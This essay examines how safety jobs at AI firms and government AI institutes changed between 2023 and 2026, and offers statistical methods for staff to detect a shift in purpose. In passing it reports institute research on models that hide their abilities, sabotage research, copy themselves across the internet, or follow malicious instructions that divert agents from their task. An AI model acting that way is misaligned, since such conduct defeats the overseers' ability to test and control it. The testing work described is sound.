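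OpenAI then kept the nonprofit in control, so what the brief warned about did not formally happen. Some of the twelve might still feel that the terms they had joined under had changed, since the conversion also removed the caps on investors' profits. We can't tell from their evidence how typical they were, because all of them had left and people who cared less about the nonprofit had little reason to sign.

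### The word "safely"

Alnoor Ebrahim, whose earlier work with Battilana and Mair treated mission drift as a failure of governance, noticed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission in its latest tax filing. The filing covered 2024, but Altman signed it on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the conversion.

Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording in every filing since 2016. OpenAI's aim that year was to "help the world build safe AI technology". In 2021 it said its goal was to develop safe AI itself and deploy it responsibly. The phrase "safely benefits humanity" first appeared in 2022. In the 2024 filing, OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence, which says that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Every earlier filing mentioned safe AI in some form, but only two contained the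 word "safely", contrary to Gioino's claim that all of them did.

Ebrahim (2026) took the deletion as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety, and argued that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for a goal no longer in their mission. The worry is reasonable, because US tax authorities can use a nonprofit's mission statement to judge whether it is keeping to its purpose. But the new sentence is almost the same as the one that opens OpenAI's 2018 Charter, so the company did not invent it for the conversion. The attorneys general also secured a specific safety duty that doesn't depend on the word "safely". A tester who wants to know whether the board must take a dangerous result seriously would learn more from that duty than from the tax filing.

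OpenAI also deleted the words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which attracted less attention. Neither change altered anyone's duties. The deleted words had become hard to defend because the company had a very large computing bill and investors who expected a return. Removing them made the statement more accurate, though a researcher who joined because of them might not find that reassuring.

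### Anthropic's framework and share sale

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework introduced in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or deploying any model that became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. The pause would last until the safeguards caught up, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped these commitments in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might not make the world safer. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises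 regular public reports on risk.

The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have foreseen its competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. A commitment to pause is also most useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause, because it needs no promise to do what it would do anyway. The case for the change is stronger if Anthropic later learned, for example, that governments would regulate more slowly than it had hoped, or that its promise was not persuading others to make similar ones.

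The change affects how safety staff can use a test result. In 2025, a tester who found that a model was too dangerous for the safeguards Anthropic had ready could tell the company that its own policy required a pause. A year later, the same result would go into a risk report as an argument for executives to weigh. The difference might be small in practice, because Anthropic wrote the old policy, could always revise it and judged its own compliance.

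Of these cases, this one comes closest to a demonstrable change in safety roles, because Anthropic formally changed the consequences of safety staff's work. It does not show that Anthropic moved any staff, cut their computing power or ignored a result. The promised risk reports may even have given them more to do.

Once Anthropic sells shares to the public, as it plans to, outside shareholders might press it to spend less on safety, but its filing of 26 October 2026 gives them very few votes. Fortune reported that month that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing this vote.

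The arrangement protects the mission better from shareholders than from the founders. The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still sell, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and reduce the value of employees' shares. A safety researcher could then feel pressure from colleagues as well as managers. That hasn't been shown to happen at Anthropic, and the filing by itself didn't change anyone's responsibilities.

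On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US research and campaigning non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories, who include Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

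Anthropic has long answered this kind of criticism by saying that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Much of the disagreement is about whether that is true. A safety researcher at Anthropic may do a great deal of good, even while the company races, if its presence makes competitors more careful. If it mainly makes the race faster, the same researcher could do excellent work and still help increase the danger. The signatories' case doesn't require the researcher's job to have changed, since they could have objected to the company's strategy from the beginning.

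### Google, OpenAI and military customers

Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google could still sell other services to armed forces. On 4 February 2025, it removed the weapons promise from its AI principles, along with a promise about surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law in the revised principles.

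Many DeepMind staff had reason to expect more than this. According to TIME, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders secured a promise that the military would not use its technology. In May 2024, about 200 employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. In April 2025, after Google removed the pledge, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of that change and partly because of Google's work for the Israeli government. Joining a union is a form of what Hirschman calls voice, but a union can bargain for a group instead of relying on one employee's access to a manager.

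OpenAI's staff faced a similar question a year later. Charity Navigator, which rates charities, lists a March 2026 BBC report that OpenAI changed its deal with the US military after a backlash. It also lists an NPR report that OpenAI's robotics leader resigned over the subject. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the contract. OpenAI's directors are allowed to consider the revenue from a military contract if it is an ordinary sale, but not if it counts as a safety and security issue.

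A military customer can change the purpose of a safety job even if the daily work stays the same. A tester at DeepMind might check whether a general-purpose model follows instructions reliably and refuses dangerous requests. If Google sells that model to a defence ministry, the tester's work on reliability also helps the ministry. Some staff would welcome this, since a soldier using an unreliable model could kill the wrong people. Others took the job on the understanding that they would never contribute to a weapon, so for them its purpose has changed.

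The evidence that a safety role had really changed would be stronger if managers asked the tester to remove refusals for a military version or to stop reporting certain faults. The 2024 letter and the 2025 union campaign were about who would use DeepMind's technology, and neither identified a safety team that Google had redirected in this way. Google did withdraw a promise to its staff, but the effect on a particular safety role depends on which models the person works on and who buys them. If the contract is classified, the employee may not be allowed to know who the buyer is.

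## What changed for staff when governments redirected their AI institutes?

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute in a speech at a security conference in Munich. He needed nobody's permission, unlike OpenAI, which had to satisfy two attorneys general before it could restructure. The Trump administration renamed its institute four months later. In July, Kyle pressed the Alan Turing Institute, a British research charity that depends heavily on public money, to shift towards defence.

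Staff at the three bodies had different experiences. AISI dropped bias and discrimination from its plans, but most of its research continued and it later received more money. The American center took on new tasks, lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing its research. The Turing was already cutting jobs when Kyle intervened, so its staff had to worry about both keeping their jobs and what those jobs were for.

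### What AISI was for in 2023

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in November 2023. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Staff would test whether models could help people launch cyber attacks or make weapons, how easily people could bypass a model's safeguards, and whether humans might lose control of a model. They would also study effects on society, such as psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, damage to democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

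The paper said that both safety and security were in scope, so security was not a new subject in 2025. The government also promised to share the institute's work with the world where it could do so safely. The institute was not a regulator, and its staff could not certify a model as safe or stop its release. Their work therefore mattered only if ministers, companies or other researchers used the results.

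The paper said that the institute would adjust its activities within its overall mission, and that the list of things to test would probably expand. Anyone who read it before joining therefore knew the work would change, and could hardly complain about a new priority. But someone who joined to measure whether chatbots treat women worse than men could also point to a published sentence that made this part of the institute's job.

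### What Kyle announced

The UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ian Hogarth, its chair, supported Kyle's account, saying it had focused on security from the start. The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation.

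Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, that other parts of the department were dealing with bias. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and work to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. In a statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on".

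That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which named biased outputs and discrimination among the harms that staff would measure and suggested that they might build tools to find bias in training data. The paper had not listed freedom of speech as something to test, so excluding it removed little from the planned work. Kyle could reply that the paper set out a plan and doesn't show how staff actually spent their time. The announcements did not give the number of people, if any, who were working on bias at the institute by 2025.

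Kyle could fairly argue that moving a subject elsewhere is different from abandoning it, but AISI had access to leading models before their release, and the other programmes, as he described them, did not. A researcher who moved to one of those programmes could still work on bias but might be unable to test a new model for discrimination before the public started using it.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle justified the change by saying that the institute's staff "are not politicians". This is a fair point, since deciding what counts as bias requires political judgment, and an institute that avoids the question may find it easier to keep the trust of successive governments. A less flattering explanation is that Britain wanted to stay on good terms with the Trump administration, which had taken office the month before and was hostile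 to this kind of research. No public document shows that this was Kyle's motive.

Some people overestimated the change. Kyle had said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how it could happen. The trade publication Computing still wrote, in *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, that the institute would stop focusing on bias and "the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime.

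### What AISI's staff worked on afterwards

In May 2025, the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which can be used to check Kyle's promise. The table compares the four subjects of testing in the 2023 paper with the closest work in the new agenda.

| Subject in 2023 | Closest work in the 2025 agenda | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Help for attackers and weapon-makers | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse | Crime became a subject of its own |
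| Effects on society | Human influence, societal resilience | Manipulation stayed and risks to jobs and markets came in, but bias and discrimination are not among the listed risks |
| Strength of safeguards | Safeguard analysis | Very little |
| Loss of human control | Autonomous systems | The work became more detailed, with plans to test whether models hide their abilities or sabotage research |

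Kyle was mostly right about the institute but wrong about one part of its remit. Staff who tested whether models could copy themselves across the internet had the same purpose in May as in January, and more to do. Someone who had joined to study discrimination could have kept the same job and salary, but the institute no longer listed discrimination among the problems it worked on.

The word "security" also describes the new agenda rather badly. Societal resilience, a new activity for 2025, covers over-reliance on AI, changes in the labour market and the danger that many AI agents acting at once could destabilise financial markets. The AI Security Institute has since explained the societal resilience team's work partly by citing chatbots that influenced young people towards self-harm and schools that are struggling with AI tools. In April 2026 it published research on making chatbots less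 sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Ministers presumably wanted more than work on spies and hackers, or they would have cut these projects too.

The AI Security Institute also expanded its work on alignment. Its May 2025 post *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* describes the team's subject as AI systems that pursue a harmful course of action outside human control. In July 2025 the institute launched a grant programme for alignment research with more than £15 million from several backers. It later raised the total to £27 million and chose 60 projects from over 800 applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant went to a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, to design a system that would be safer because its parts check each other's reasoning.

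An institute's resources can be a better guide to its work than its list of subjects, because it can keep a topic on its website after most of the people working on it have left. The AI Security Institute looks well resourced, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff by the middle of 2026. In October the government promised another £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. These totals don't show how much goes to each team, so a quiet shift towards cyber work remains possible.

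The strongest evidence that AISI still deals with safety is a letter that its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. The institute published it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. The directors wrote that they believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026).

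The Straits Times also quoted the directors as saying that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", but the transcript shows that Burnham said this himself. The letter is still about the danger that had most worried the institute's founders, and staff who joined in 2023 because of that danger could reasonably feel that the prime minister was listening to them.

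Kyle had also limited publishing. In Munich he said that he had told the institute to test models from any country, and that the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. The AI Security Institute has continued to publish tests of named models, though this limit might have ended the original promise to inform the world. In 2026 it published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated cyber attacks from start to finish. The institute does keep some work private. Its agenda understandably gives no details of its research on dual-use science, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

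The secrecy also makes it harder to assess a criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group that is often critical of the industry. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, she was less concerned about bias than about the armed forces. She warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could get models approved for defence use before they were ready, and said testers should be insulated from partnerships with the companies. The published cyber tests do not look superficial, but outsiders cannot see what the institute tells the Ministry of Defence.

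Khlaaf's point about partnerships has some merit. The press release about the renaming also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services, so the government was courting a company whose models its institute tests. OpenAI has since contributed £5.6 million to the alignment grants, about a fifth of the total. That money goes to outside researchers, not the testers, so the conflict of interest is fairly mild. AISI is probably under more pressure to maintain access, since it needs the companies' consent to test their models early.

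There is no well-known case of an AISI employee resigning over the new name. The leadership changed in 2026, but the changes did not look like a purge of people who cared about safety. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director until de Zoete, who had advised Sunak's government on AI, took over. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced the promotion of Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, who had previously worked on governance at OpenAI.

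### New instructions and a new name in the United States

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left a few weeks later.

In March WIRED reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the institute's partner scientists. Their agreement had listed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness among the skills NIST expected of them. NIST removed all three from the new version and asked the partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It also removed work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from.

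These scientists worked for universities, companies and non-profits that had joined a consortium, so the instructions did not change anyone's employment. But they did change what kind of help the institute's own staff could request. A partner who had studied whether models discriminate by race or sex would still find "bias" in the agreement, but NIST now seemed to use the word for models with the wrong political opinions. Kyle, by contrast, had told Parliament which subject he was removing.

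In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would still test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. It would also compare American systems with those of rival countries, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and oppose foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome.

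*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the renaming as more than cosmetic, which seems right, though it affected some jobs far more than others. It might have changed nothing for a biologist who tested models. It changed much more for someone who negotiated common safety standards with other countries, since that person might now have to argue against those countries' rules.

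The center's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shows how the old and new purposes could combine. In late September 2025 the center reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. That finding would matter to a safety tester under any government. Staff also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, which fits the new purpose better. Even sound tests can give a partial picture if staff are freer to publish the faults of foreign models than those of American ones.

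### Directors, publication and the White House in 2026

The center lost two directors in 2026. In April the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since been acting director on top of his main job. An acting director with another job can keep the tests running, but may have little time to negotiate with AI companies or to defend staff whose results annoy somebody powerful.

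The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. By August members of Congress were asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Some secrecy about dangerous abilities is sensible, but a general halt stops outside researchers from checking the center's methods. The halt would matter more than the center's name to an employee who took the job to inform the public.

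By November the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, not just for machines far more capable than people, so testers need not expect different work because of the new name.

ABC News also reported that the White House had become involved in running the center. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. It is not publicly known how often its leaders report to that office or whether anyone has changed a finding as a result.

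Critics fear that political staff could soften results to please the technology industry. Suppose a tester finds a serious flaw in an American company's model a week before the president is due to praise the company in public. If the report goes first to the Commerce Department, officials there can record it and send it to the company as usual. If a White House aide sees it first, the aide can suggest that the center wait a week. Because the arrangement is informal, the tester may not know whether the suggestion is an order, and Congress may later find no record of it.

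The same aide could also help the tester. A small office in a standards agency has little leverage over a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a call from the White House might get the flaw fixed that afternoon. This is part of the case for the arrangement. ABC News reported that some people think the arrangement could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. The center needs money, since it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

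Much of the government's attention to AI is in the White House. When Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wanted a comprehensive approach to AI safety, they wrote to Jay Clayton, who chairs a White House task force on the subject, and Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. A center with no access to these officials might keep its independence but have no influence on their decisions.

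AISI's experience suggests that an institute can be close to political leaders and still speak publicly. Its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Burnham published its directors' warning letter within a day or so of receiving it. But AISI had permanent directors, a larger budget than CAISSI and a habit of publishing. If Burnham had tried to suppress the letter, people would have had some idea of what the institute normally said because it had published before. CAISSI has fewer of these protections, and it would be more reassuring if it resumed publishing while it reported to the White House.

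### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It is a charity with its own trustees, so Kyle could not rename it or give its researchers new tasks. But it relied on the government for much of its income, including a grant of £100 million over five years.

In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, that defence and national security should be at the core of its work. He also wanted executives with a suitable background to lead the change, and said the government could review the institute's longer-term funding the following year. The trustees could refuse, but they would risk losing money from the institute's largest funder.

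The Turing had worked with the armed forces and intelligence agencies for years, and defence and national security was already one of the three main themes of its strategy, alongside health and the environment. After Kyle's letter, researchers in the defence programme could expect to continue similar work with better funding. The letter was much worse news for researchers who used AI to study air pollution or hospital care, even though those subjects were no less useful to the public than before.

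Relations between staff and managers were already poor. The institute had begun a redundancy consultation in 2024, and that December more than 90 employees signed a letter expressing no confidence in its leaders. In August 2025 the BBC reported that a group of staff had complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They warned that the institute could collapse if Kyle withdrew its funding, and criticised its governance and internal culture.

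Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced her resignation on 4 September, within two months of the letter from Kyle that staff had spent the summer arguing over. The next day a government reshuffle moved Kyle to another department. His letter doesn't fully explain Innes's resignation, because many of her staff had wanted a change of leadership before he wrote it.

### Which jobs changed and which disappeared

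The Turing was cutting jobs and changing direction at the same time, so the effects on staff are easy to confuse. A researcher whose project closed in the 2024 round of cuts lost their job before Kyle had asked for any change. One who moved from a health project to a defence project in late 2025 would have kept a job, but its purpose would have changed. The turn to defence would explain only the second researcher's situation, though both might blame it.

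In February 2025, several news outlets reported that NIST, which housed the American AI institute, was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 recently hired employees. The institute was only a little over a year old, so many of its staff were recent hires. Here too, some staff feared dismissal, while others had safe jobs but no longer knew whether they could use the word "safety" in a grant agreement.

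Employers also have different duties when they cut jobs than when they change a job's purpose. In Britain, an employer that plans to make 20 or more people redundant at one establishment within 90 days must consult them first, and employees with two years' service are entitled to redundancy pay. These rules do not normally cover someone who is offered the same post and pay with a different research topic. The Turing's cuts therefore involved a formal consultation, while AISI could stop listing bias as a subject without one.

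This kind of change may not show up in headcounts at all. Suppose an institute has 100 researchers, five of whom study discrimination. It moves those five to fraud and hires 20 more people to work on cyber attacks. Its staff grows by a fifth and nobody loses a job, but no one at the institute works on discrimination any more. AISI's growth since 2023 is good evidence that ministers value it, but growth alone could not have shown whether Kyle's promise was true.

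### Why ministers can act so quickly

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament sets out its purpose, so its minister can change its name, priorities and partners by giving an instruction. Kyle announced the changes at a conference in Munich and sent his explanation to Parliament ten days later. The Commerce Department created the American center and could likewise rename it without a vote in Congress.

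Officials are supposed to carry out the lawful policies of whichever government is in office, because voters can remove a government whose priorities they dislike but not a research team. An employee who joined under one government might still feel misled when the next one changes the work, though a public body can hardly promise that elections won't affect its work.

Ministers can also add to an institute's role quickly. Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. By the end of November, his government had promised AISI another £120 million, and he had used AISI's advice to propose principles for an international agreement on AI, including independent checks on developers. He gave Sunak, a Conservative opponent, credit in front of the committee for founding the institute. AISI has now served three prime ministers from two parties and still works on most of its original subjects.

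Companies also have influence over the remit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, pointed out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the laboratories' goodwill. They praised its record, including the dozens of vulnerabilities it had found before models were released, but said that this arrangement was under threat. If a company withdrew its next model, the testers would keep their jobs and salaries but lose the model they were supposed to test, even if ministers left the remit unchanged.

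Parliament can question the institute, but it doesn't always get answers quickly. In September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete to complain that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The office may simply have been busy under a new director, but the delay still shows how little a committee can do to supervise an institute that answers to a minister.

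### What putting the institutes into law would fix

A bill in Congress, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would give the American center a basis in law. It would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

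A law could help most by making some changes slower and more public. If Congress required the center to test models for biological risks and publish a summary each year, a commerce secretary who wanted to stop would have to either openly ignore the law or persuade Congress to amend it. A tester could cite the requirement if a manager suggested dropping the work. The law could also require the center to report directly to Congress, so that a White House aide would not be the only outsider to see its results.

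The bill would be much less effective at securing money. It authorises $20 million a year, but Congress must provide the money through a separate spending law each year. Obernolte himself called the figure insufficient. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many specialist technical staff the center could hire. Even if Congress provided the full amount, the center would receive $120 million over six years, less than the extra £120 million (about $161 million) that Britain announced for AISI in a single budget.

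The law also could not guarantee a good director or honest reporting. A future president could appoint someone who did the minimum, leave the post empty, or arrange the tests so that American companies looked good. The center could meet a duty to publish with a two-page summary that left out anything embarrassing. Decisions like these do some of the worst damage to a safety job, and they are too small or too hard to prove for a court to correct.

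Staff might also dislike what comes with the legal protection. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a broader framework that would put the center into law and override many state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, it could override California's SB 53 and remove the legal backing for some safety jobs at AI companies, including testing jobs.

In Britain, people have mostly asked instead for AISI to be given powers over companies. In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. She made no commitment and replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, in an answer published as *AI Security Institute*. Baroness Lloyd gave a similar reply in October to a question about binding regulatory functions, also without making a commitment, in an answer published under the same title.

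A power to demand access to models would protect testers if a company stopped cooperating, but a minister could still tell them what to look for. To prevent that, Parliament would have to write the institute's subjects into law and choose them well. A list drawn up in 2023 might have kept a place for discrimination, but it might also have left out the risks to jobs and markets that AISI added two years later. A law that used only broad words such as "serious risks from AI" would avoid that problem, but it would also have allowed the change Kyle made.

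## How can staff tell that the purpose is changing?

AISI staff could learn about the institute's new remit from a minister's speech. Most employers make no such announcement, so employees have to work out from scattered evidence whether their job still serves the purpose they joined for. Much of that evidence is ambiguous, because organisations also rename teams, move managers and cut budgets for ordinary reasons.

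### Six kinds of sign

The table sorts the signs by what they reveal. The timings are rough generalisations from the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government institutes.

| Sign | Who can see it | How early it appears | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the mission or team name | Anyone | Unpredictable, sometimes years after the work has changed | A lawyer shortens a text, or a new minister wants a new label |
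| Reporting lines | All staff, and outsiders if someone leaks a memo | Often early, before any decision has gone differently | A manager leaves, or testers need to work more closely with engineers |
| Money and computing power | Team leaders and the people who allocate chips | Early, often months before the research suffers | The whole company is short of chips |
| Permission to publish | The researcher whose paper is held up | At the first refusal for that researcher, months later for everyone else | The findings could help an attacker |
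| Weakened commitments | Anyone who compares two versions of a policy | Often late, after executives have decided that the old rule is inconvenient | The old rule was unworkable |
| Use of results | People in the meetings where executives decide on releases | Usually last, because only a bad result reveals it | Another safeguard had already dealt with the risk |

The most visible signs are often the weakest evidence. An organisation can easily adopt a new name whether or not it plans to change the work. The same sign can also mean different things for different jobs, as Kyle's announcement did for AISI's researchers working on loss of control and those working on discrimination.

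Staff can often rule out an innocent cause by comparing their team with another. Suppose a safety researcher's experiments used to wait two days for chips and now wait two weeks. If the product teams wait just as long, the company is probably short of chips. If their wait hasn't changed, somebody has decided that safety experiments matter less. The researcher may need to ask a friend on another team, since few companies show everyone how they divide their computing power.

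Limits on publishing are harder to interpret. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, June 2026) describes a reported order to the American testing center to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. National security could explain such an order, but that explanation is less convincing if the order also stops reports that wouldn't help an attacker, such as a comparison of how often models invent facts.

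One later sign from the center suggested the opposite. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first to come out of Scale's partnership with the center. Work related to chemical risks had evidently not stopped. But because Scale published the test, it is weak evidence that the center's own staff could publish what they found.

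Employees can check whether commitments have changed if they keep the old versions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published frameworks criterion by criterion. The framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 75% for encouraging staff to speak up, partly because xAI promised to protect employees who report concerns, but only 37% for transparency. Repeating the scoring each year would show which promises a company had weakened, but not whether it had kept them.

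It also helps to know which safety work the law requires. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and European rules for laboratory staff, including those on testing models, managing risk and reporting incidents. A manager who drops a test that only the team cared about may lack time, but there are fewer innocent reasons for dropping a test the law requires.

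The most direct evidence is what executives do with test results. A tester can ask whether, after the last few bad results, anyone delayed a release, added a safeguard or explained why neither was necessary. A team whose models keep passing could go years without learning how executives respond to a bad result. Outsiders know even less. In November 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project that followed a freedom of information lawsuit.

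### Weighing several signs together

No single sign in the table is conclusive, so an employee needs a way to combine them. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable a sign is if the purpose has changed as if it has not. Suppose 30% of organisations that have changed a team's purpose also rename the team in a given year, and 20% of other organisations rename a team. The likelihood ratio of a renaming is 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5. A sign with a ratio above 1 is evidence that the purpose has changed, and a sign with a ratio below 1 is evidence that it has not.

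To use the ratio, the employee first turns the starting probability into odds by dividing the probability that the purpose has changed by the probability that it has not. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The employee then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new sign, and divides the result by one plus the result to turn it back into a probability.

The numbers in this example are invented. An employee thinks there is a 20% chance that the team's purpose has changed and then sees four signs over a year.

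| Invented sign | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.25 | 20% |
| The company renames the team | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| The team loses its separate reporting line | 3 | 1.125 | 53% |
| The team stops publishing | 4 | 4.5 | 82% |
| The company hires people for the team's original research | 0.4 | 1.8 | 64% |

The hiring lowers the probability because a company that had lost interest in the research would be less likely to pay for more of it. An employee who noted only worrying signs would have left the probability at 82%.

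This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, given whether or not the purpose has changed, but they may not be. If the company renamed the team and moved its reporting line in a single reorganisation, someone who knows about the new reporting line learns little from the new name. Counting only the stronger of the two signs gives odds of 0.25 × 3 × 4 × 0.4 = 1.2, or a probability of about 55%. This is only a rule of thumb, but it's better than counting one decision twice. Similarly, three colleagues repeating the same rumour should count as one piece of evidence.

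The answer also depends heavily on the employee's starting estimate. If two colleagues agree about all four likelihood ratios, but one starts at 5% and the other at 50%, they will finish at about 27% and 88%. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, so arguing about the latest memo is unlikely to settle their disagreement. They might do better to discuss why one trusted the company so much more to begin with.

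Nobody has the data to measure these ratios for AI companies, and small errors can change the result. If the ratio for the halt in publication were 2 instead of 4, the final figure in the table would be 47%. The figures are too rough to justify a resignation by themselves. The method is still useful because it makes the employee consider how likely each sign would have been if nothing had changed, which is easy to forget after an upsetting meeting.

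### False alarms and late detection

In the example, the change either has or hasn't already happened. In a real job it could happen in any month, and the employee has to decide when there is enough evidence to act. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. One early application was factory quality control, where a machine can start making slightly worse parts without breaking down.

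Any method for detecting a change of purpose has to trade false alarms against delay. A factory inspector who stops the machine at the first odd part will often stop it for nothing, but waiting to be certain will let many bad parts through. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, calls the hasty inspector "trigger-happy" and treats the balance between the two errors as the essence of the problem.

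The simplest method, the Shewhart chart, tests each observation separately. If the employee in the invented example had worried only about signs with a ratio above 5, they would never have raised an alarm, because the strongest sign had a ratio of 4. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that this method loses information by ignoring past observations.

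The CUSUM ("cumulative sum") method keeps that information. In a simplified version, the employee starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new sign. If the score falls below 1, the employee resets it to 1. Statisticians usually add logarithms instead, which gives the same result. In the example, the score goes from 1.5 to 4.5 to 18, then down to 7.2. An alarm set at 10 would sound when the team stopped publishing. One set at 4 would sound earlier, when the team lost its reporting line, and one set at 20 would not sound.

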